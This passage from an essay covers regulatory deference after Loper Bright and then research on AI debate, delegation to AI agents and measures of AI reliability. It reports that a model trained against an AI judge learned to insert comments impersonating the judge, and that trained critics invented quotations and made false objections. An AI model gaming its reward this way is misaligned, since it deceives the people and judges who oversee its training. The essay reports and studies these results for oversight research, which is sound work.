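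How much mass-produced comments matter depends on what an agency uses comments for. A certified emissions record is as good evidence as it was before, whoever wrote the covering letter. But the number of comments used to partly show how strongly people felt, because writing one took an evening. When a campaign can produce thousands in minutes, the number becomes cheap talk. Staff must also search the comments for the few that contain evidence, which brings back the problem of limited time in Cotton and Dellis's model. A small group that has a real study but no software to generate comments is likely to lose the most.

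### From expert agencies to judges

In June 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the 1984 decision under which courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. *Chevron* was also about air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency had let a company treat a whole plant as a single source, so that it could offset higher emissions from one part with lower emissions from another. The new case, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, was about whether herring boats had to pay for the observers the government put on board. Judges must now find the best reading of an unclear statute themselves, though they may still give weight to the agency's view.

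Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that "agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities". He answered the objection that many such questions are technical by saying that the parties and others who file briefs know the subject thoroughly, and that judges have the benefit of hearing them. Milgrom and Roberts would make almost exactly the same argument for opposed advocates. Justice Kagan's dissent gives examples of what judges will have to decide, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein.

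A judge has little precision on such a question but is trained to notice what a party has left out. The agency can still explain the chemistry in court, but it does so as an advocate, and the judge has to decide how far to believe it. She also usually has to uphold or reject the agency's reading rather than settle on a point in between. The earlier comparison between deciding alone and choosing between two proposals suggests that this procedure works well only if the judge can tell the better case from the worse. It works least well for people who are not in court, such as the patients who breathe the smoke.

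Even after the change, if a statute gives an agency discretion, the court only checks that the agency stayed within it and reasoned properly. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies over how much an environmental review should cover. A legislature that trusts an agency's expertise can still delegate to it, but must do so clearly in the statute.

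The best measure of what was at stake comes from before the decision. Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, studied more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77% of the time when the court applied *Chevron* and 39% when it decided the question afresh. The gap overstates the effect of deference, because judges could choose the approach after seeing the case and may have chosen *Chevron* when they already agreed with the agency. Win rates since 2024 could stay the same even if the decision had changed a great deal, because agencies now know that judges will review their rules more closely and may write more cautious ones, while opponents may bring weaker cases.

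Net neutrality shows how judges may add stability. The Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, reading the same statute differently each time. The reversals followed changes of president, and no engineering discovery explained them. In January 2025 a federal appeals court cited *Loper Bright* and struck the rules down, holding that the statute did not allow them. The judges know less about networks than the commission does, but the next president's appointees can't simply reverse the court's reading, whether or not it is the best one. If Congress dislikes the result, it can change the statute.

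## AI systems as judges, advocates and delegates

An AI system can take any of the roles in this theory, whether arguing a case, judging between two cases, or making the decision as the agent. In each role, people depend on a system that may know more than they do and have slightly different aims.

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge, who is either a person or a weaker model. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The consultant is like an industry group that lobbies a regulator unopposed.

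Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They reasoned that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the results of experiments in 2024 as mixed. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. A Google DeepMind team let the judge see everything and found weaker gains or none. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden passage. Three studies from 2026 test whether debate still helps without that advantage.

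### A critic the judge can check

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic then agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argues for its solution and there is no critic. The tests covered 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids.

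The table shows how much better the judge did with debate than with consultancy. The score averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
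|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. The first gain is partly due to the wording of the judge's instructions, and falls to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

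Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the bottom two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking when there was a critic.

This second condition is close to the distinction between verifiable evidence and cheap talk. A critic that names an input on which the program fails has given the judge evidence, but if the judge only notes the disagreement without running the program on that input, the criticism is no more useful to it than cheap talk.

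A judge's own ability to solve the problems does not explain whether it gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it fits the idea that discrimination and precision are separate abilities.

Debate helped mostly by getting the judge to reject more wrong solutions. In the top three pairings, it cut the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A proposer arguing alone made the judge more likely to approve both correct and wrong solutions. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate.

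Rebuttals made no measurable difference either. In the three pairings that gained, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the whole debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. The useful part of the procedure therefore requires only one independent critique.

Unlike an opposed advocate, the critic here can agree with the proposer, which makes it closer to a second expert whose information may be better than the judge's. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. In every pairing the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results cannot show whether one alone would be enough.

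### Advocates trained to win

Nobody trained those debaters to win. Such training matters because it rewards a model for whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

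In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge votes on it eight times. The model's reward is the share of votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also plays a critic, whose reward is the share of votes against the solution, so the solver and critic have exactly opposed incentives. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for votes against them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

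Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and stayed near its peak. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model. The two-point gain is modest, and the stability probably matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop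 training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. A rebuttal by the solver helped the weakened judge, though it had not helped the normal judge in preliminary tests. Training went best with a critic and a rebuttal, less well with a critic alone, and worst with neither. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a model almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

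This seems to support Milgrom and Roberts's claim that opposition can make up for a lack of competence, but the advocates did not behave like people showing certified records. Before the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's rebuttal used capital letters and accused the critic. The judge made better decisions with these arguments than without them, but the procedure did not train either side to be honest.

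The result also depended on a word limit. In early tests without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training tends to produce players that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They tested limits of up to 150 words, which may be too short to explain a subtle mistake. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) with easier problems, in which accuracy improved but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

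### The same debaters before different judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept the debaters the same and varied the judge. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns arguing for one of the claims. The judges chose a claim before and after each debate.

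The human experiments had 507 participants in five conditions, including debate, consultancy and group discussion. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Some of the AI judges received no instructions about what to believe, and others were told to hold either the correct belief or the mistaken one.

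| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |
| GPT-4o, given a belief | 54% | 61% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a belief | 50% | 60% | Yes |

The table includes only some of the AI judges, but it shows that the paper's title is too broad. Three AI judges improved significantly in at least one setting. Most of the others changed little, and a few got worse.

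People who heard a single consultant went from 51% correct to 49%, ending about nine points below the debate group. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, so that gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence for debate comes mainly from the improvement within the debate group, which started from an unusually low 41%. Even after the debate, its members did only a little better than random guessing.

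Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges' training data probably included the facts, so judges without an assigned belief had little to learn from the debate. Judges with a mistaken belief had been instructed to hold it, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Their changes of answer may therefore reflect how they handled these conflicting instructions more than how well they weighed the arguments.

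Carro and colleagues also combined judges into panels. When groups of people voted after hearing a debate, with more confident members' votes counting for more, their accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI panels, and seven judges were no better than three. Discussion helped only panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. When copies of a single model had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies of one model are likely to share errors, so adding more of them provides little new information.

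### How the results fit together

In all three studies, hearing one side was a poor way to find the truth. A lone advocate led Elasky and colleagues' judges to approve more solutions of every kind, gradually corrupted the judge in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, and did not make people more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The studies also show that adding an opponent doesn't automatically fix this.

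Studies conflict over whether longer debates help. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, while Kenton and colleagues found that they helped a weakened judge. Training may explain the difference. A critic trained to win before a weak judge learns to bluff, so the solver needs a chance to answer. Without that training, a critic is less likely to bluff, and its opening statement already contains most of what it can contribute.

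Studies also conflict on whether debate helps weak judges. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge gained the most from extra debate, but the smallest judge in Elasky and colleagues' study gained nothing, and in a third study debate made Gemma-3-4B much worse. One reason is that the studies compared debate with different alternatives. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the alternative was training without a critic, in which the solver keeps learning to fool the weak judge, so debate had a lot to prevent. In the other two, the alternative was a model that had not trained against that judge.

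The studies also vary different kinds of competence. Elasky and colleagues' pairings differ in the judge's precision relative to the critic's and in whether the judge checks claims, which is part of discrimination. Kenton and colleagues reduce precision and discrimination together by taking away the judge's reasoning. Carro and colleagues vary the judge's initial beliefs, and a misinformed judge has a different problem from an uninformed one. None of the studies isolates strategic sophistication, although it could have helped Kenton and colleagues' judge deal with invented quotations.

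Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not overwhelmingly so. That would resemble the hump-shaped value of a hearing for a regulator who must adopt one of two proposals. The evidence for their suggestion is thin, because the human judges were presumably further from the debaters' ability than any of the model judges and still gained from debate. The judges also differed in many ways besides ability.

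All three studies used questions with known answers so that researchers could measure the judge's accuracy. A regulator would want to use debate on questions without known answers, where a critic may be unable to produce anything as easy to check as a failed program.

### Why delegating every decision requires total trust

A principal can also skip the debate and let the AI system decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a system with imperfect values is good enough to delegate to. The answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options it has access to.

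Suppose first that the system shares the principal's values. Dorst and colleagues (2021) show that she can delegate every possible decision to it without expecting to lose by doing so only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that, for any quantity and any threshold t, if she learns that the system's estimate of the quantity is at least t, her own estimate is then at least t too.

A single failure of trust is enough to create a decision that a regulator should not delegate to an AI system. Suppose she learns that when the system predicts a new filter will save at least 10 million dollars, it saves only 8 million on average. If someone offers her the filter for 10 million, the system will buy it exactly when it predicts savings of at least that much, and she will lose 2 million on average when it does. She would do better to refuse the offer herself. She may still be right to let the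 system make many other purchases.

If the system may also have different values, delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. Whenever the principal would prefer one action to another after learning the system's exact beliefs and values, the system must prefer it too. The proof by Herrmann and colleagues again constructs a decision from any disagreement. If the system has the beliefs and values that produce the disagreement, the decision offers only the two disputed actions. Otherwise, every choice gives the same result. Delegating that decision can only hurt the principal.

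This argument works only if the set of possible decisions is very large and includes ones built to exploit the disagreement. A narrow set requires much less trust. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a principal thinks the chance of rain is 50% and will be offered a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains. The system's forecast is always either 60% or 40%. She knows that these forecasts are far too cautious, and that it always rains when the forecast is 60% and never when it is 40%.

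She should let the system decide whether to buy, whatever the price, even though she would often overrule it if she saw its forecasts. At 50 cents, it buys exactly when it will rain. At 30 cents it always buys and at 90 cents it never does, which is what she would have done without seeing its forecasts. But if she saw a forecast of 60%, she would happily pay 90 cents for a ticket that the system would not buy.

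### How accuracy and reach can outweigh misaligned values

In another of their examples, the principal can open a box or leave it closed. If she opens a box, she receives one of the payoffs listed for it, each equally likely. The agent can reach two boxes that she cannot.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
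| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Agent only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Agent only |

One box comes up at random from those the decision-maker can reach. On her own, the principal can reach three boxes. She opens box 1, is indifferent about opening box 2, and leaves box 3 closed, for an average payoff of (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67. An agent with the same beliefs and values can reach two more boxes, which raises her average payoff to (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5, or 1.90. The whole gain comes from the agent's wider reach, since its judgment is no better than hers.

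If the agent also receives a commission, worth 3 to it, for every box it opens, it will open box 3 as well, and the principal will lose 1.67 whenever that box comes up. Her average payoff falls to 1.57, still more than twice what she gets alone. If the same agent could reach only the first three boxes, her average payoff from delegating would be only 0.11, and she should keep the decision. Whether the agent's values are good enough for her to delegate therefore depends on which boxes it can reach.

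Accuracy can have the same effect. Suppose the agent with the commission can reach only the first three boxes but sees inside each one before deciding. It opens a box if the payoff is above −3. No payoff in the table lies between −3 and 0, so it opens only the boxes she would want open. She gets 3.22 on average, and the commission does no harm. But if the commission were worth 11, the agent would open every box it could reach, and its accuracy would not help her.

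Giving the agent more options can also make delegation worse. If boxes 4 and 5 are replaced with boxes that always lose the principal 2, the agent with a commission of 3 opens them, and the principal's average payoff falls to −0.73. An AI system that can move money or sign contracts has many options that its user lacks, and some of them may be like these boxes.

Herrmann and colleagues score each alternative as the losses from wrong decisions minus the gains from right ones, so lower is better. In the example without a commission, the principal scores −0.11 and the agent −1.57. Both the score and the average payoff favour delegation. But the score also counts a payoff the principal missed as a loss, so the difference in scores is 1.46, while delegation gains her only 1.23. Average payoff is the safer guide for a decision about money, because she could pay the agent too much if she treated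 the difference in scores as the most she should pay.

A principal who doesn't know the size of the commission can average over the possibilities. This is less cautious than Dworczak and Smolin's worst-case rule, and it works only if she has sensible beliefs about the system's values.

### When more information makes delegation worse

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, shows that an agent who knows more is not always a better agent. In Xu's model, an algorithm makes a prediction that everyone can see. The principal then either acts on it or delegates to a human agent, who also has private information and may have different aims.

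Xu's example is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each report of maltreatment a risk score. Very high scores lead automatically to an investigation. In other cases, a social worker decides whether to investigate after seeing the score and the rest of the file. The worker may notice things the algorithm can't detect, but might investigate too rarely because each investigation takes their time and effort.

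In an example with invented numbers, the principal loses 7 if she fails to investigate when a child is at risk and 3 if she investigates needlessly, so she wants to investigate whenever the risk is above 30%. The worker wants to investigate only above 60%. The algorithm estimates the risk at 70% for one group of cases, and the worker then revises that estimate up or down using his own information.

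| Worker's own information | His final estimate of the risk | Principal's expected loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 65% or 75% | 0.9 |
| Moderate | 50% or 90% | 1.9 |
| Strong | 10% or 90% | 0.4 |

Weak information never changes what the worker does, so he investigates every case, as she would. Moderate information sometimes lowers his estimate to 50%. He then drops the case although she would still investigate it, and her loss more than doubles. Strong information leads him to drop only cases that she would also drop if she knew what he knows. So the worker's information helps her only if it is strong enough to move his estimate past the range where they disagree, from 30% to 60%.

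The harm disappears if the principal can make the decision herself. With a moderately informed worker, she would order an investigation in every case and lose 0.9. Xu proves that a better-informed agent never hurts a principal who can choose between delegating and acting herself. A rule that a person must always decide takes away that choice. Xu cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and treats this as a requirement to delegate to a person. That is a strict reading, since someone can oversee a system without making every decision.

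Improving the algorithm can do harm even when the principal has this choice. Suppose that 40% of reports involve a child at risk and that the worker's own information is right 80% of the time. Without an algorithm, he investigates whenever his information points to danger, and the principal's expected loss is 0.92. Adding an algorithm that is right 75% of the time raises her expected loss to 1.15.

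This happens because a low score reduces the estimated risk to 18%. If the worker's own information then points to danger, his estimate rises only to 47%, which would be high enough for her to investigate but is too low for him. He therefore never investigates a case with a low score, whatever his own information shows. She can't see that information, so she has no reason to investigate either.

An algorithm that is right 90% of the time reduces the expected loss to 0.46, because both of them can then rely on the score. If the designers can't get above 75% accuracy, they should make the low score less reassuring. Suppose a child with a low score now has a 27% risk, which is just high enough for the worker to act if his own information points to danger. A child with a high score still has a 67% risk, though fewer of the children at risk now receive a high score. The expected loss is then 0.88,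 slightly lower than with no algorithm. Xu shows that when the most accurate algorithm isn't the best one, the best design generally gives as much information as possible in one direction and less in the other.

To do this, the designers must know how the worker's aims differ from the principal's and how good his information is. They must also be willing to publish a prediction they have deliberately made less accurate, which may be hard to defend to a family or a court.

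### When a less accurate AI improves the joint decision

*Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models an AI adviser that always reports its assessment honestly to a human, who then makes the decision. The human wants to be right but also cares how he looks compared with the AI. He may enjoy being right when the AI is wrong. If he is wrong, he would prefer the AI to be wrong too, so that they share the blame.

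Suppose a doctor must decide whether a scan shows a disease, and 60% of patients are healthy. The doctor's own reading is right 80% of the time. His payoff is 1 if he is right, −1 if he and the AI are both wrong, and −3 if he is wrong after overruling an AI that was right, perhaps because a lawyer will ask why he ignored it.

If the AI is right less than 75% of the time, the doctor uses both opinions and diagnoses the disease only when he and the AI both see it. When the AI's accuracy is just below 75%, the final diagnosis is right about 81% of the time. Once the AI's accuracy passes 75%, the doctor does best to follow it in every case, because that protects him from blame. The accuracy of the final diagnosis then drops to 75%, and the AI's accuracy must rise to 81% before patients are as well off as they were just below the threshold.

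This drop occurs because the AI has become accurate enough for the doctor to avoid blame by following it. His own reading is still more accurate than the AI's at that point, but he no longer uses it. The hospital could reduce the penalty for overruling the AI, which would raise the level of AI accuracy at which he starts to defer. In this example, if the doctor cared only about being right, he would use both opinions until the AI was about 86% accurate, and the final diagnosis would not suddenly become less accurate when he began to follow the AI.

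Lagziel and Tsodikovich find the reverse when the human cares more about outdoing the AI. Suppose the AI is now right 80% of the time, and the doctor gains 3 from being right when the AI is wrong and loses 1 from being wrong, whether or not the AI is right. Training that raises the doctor's own accuracy just past 75% then makes his patients worse off, because he begins to ignore the AI and the share of correct diagnoses falls from 81% to 75%.

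These results and Xu's have a common cause. More accurate information changes how a person with his own interests behaves, and the harm from that change can outweigh the benefit of the information. In the model of Lagziel and Tsodikovich, the danger is greatest when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, because each then has the most to add to the other's opinion. If one is far more accurate, ignoring the other does little harm.

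### How reliable, and how far from the target

To apply the earlier delegation thresholds to an AI system, a principal needs to know its discrimination, λ, and its displacement, d. There is now some evidence on both, but little of it is in the form she needs.

The best-known measure of reliability is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes for a 50% chance of success. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent results by up to 20%.

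A principal who wants to delegate will usually need better odds than 50%, and the horizon for 80% success can be far shorter. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The UK AI Security Institute calculated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the 80% horizon doubles about every four months.

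A horizon measures how often a system fails but not how badly. Suppose two systems each set the right sulphur limit 80% of the time, but when they fail, one misses by 5 milligrams and the other by 50. Their expected losses are 0.05 and 5, a hundredfold difference. The principal also needs to know whether she would notice a failure in time to correct it. Her tasks may also be quite unlike those the system was tested on.

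Displacement is harder to measure because measuring it requires knowing what the user wants. *Et Tu, Brute?* (September 2026) studies personal AI agents whose recommendations vary with the user's wealth. Such variation can be appropriate, since the best flight or pension for a rich person may differ from the best one for a poor person. It becomes displacement if the agent changes its recommendation more than the user's goals justify.

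If it does, the average displacement across users can be very misleading. Suppose an agent aims 0.3 too high for rich users and 0.3 too low for poor ones, in equal numbers. The average displacement is zero, but each user faces a squared bias of 0.09. If the agent's λ is 10, a user who assumed the average applied to her would delegate whenever her own λ was below 10. Given the displacement she actually faces, she should delegate only if her λ is below about 3.6. A user whose λ is 6 and who relied on the average would therefore delegate decisions that she makes better herself.

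A principal can learn more about her own case by trying the system out. Herrmann and colleagues simulate a principal who alternates between delegating and deciding for herself, and gradually does more of whichever has had the higher payoffs. In their simulations she usually finds the better choice if payoffs don't vary too much. They warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because a single error may do more harm than she can accept. It also requires her to see the true payoff of each decision, not just a proxy.
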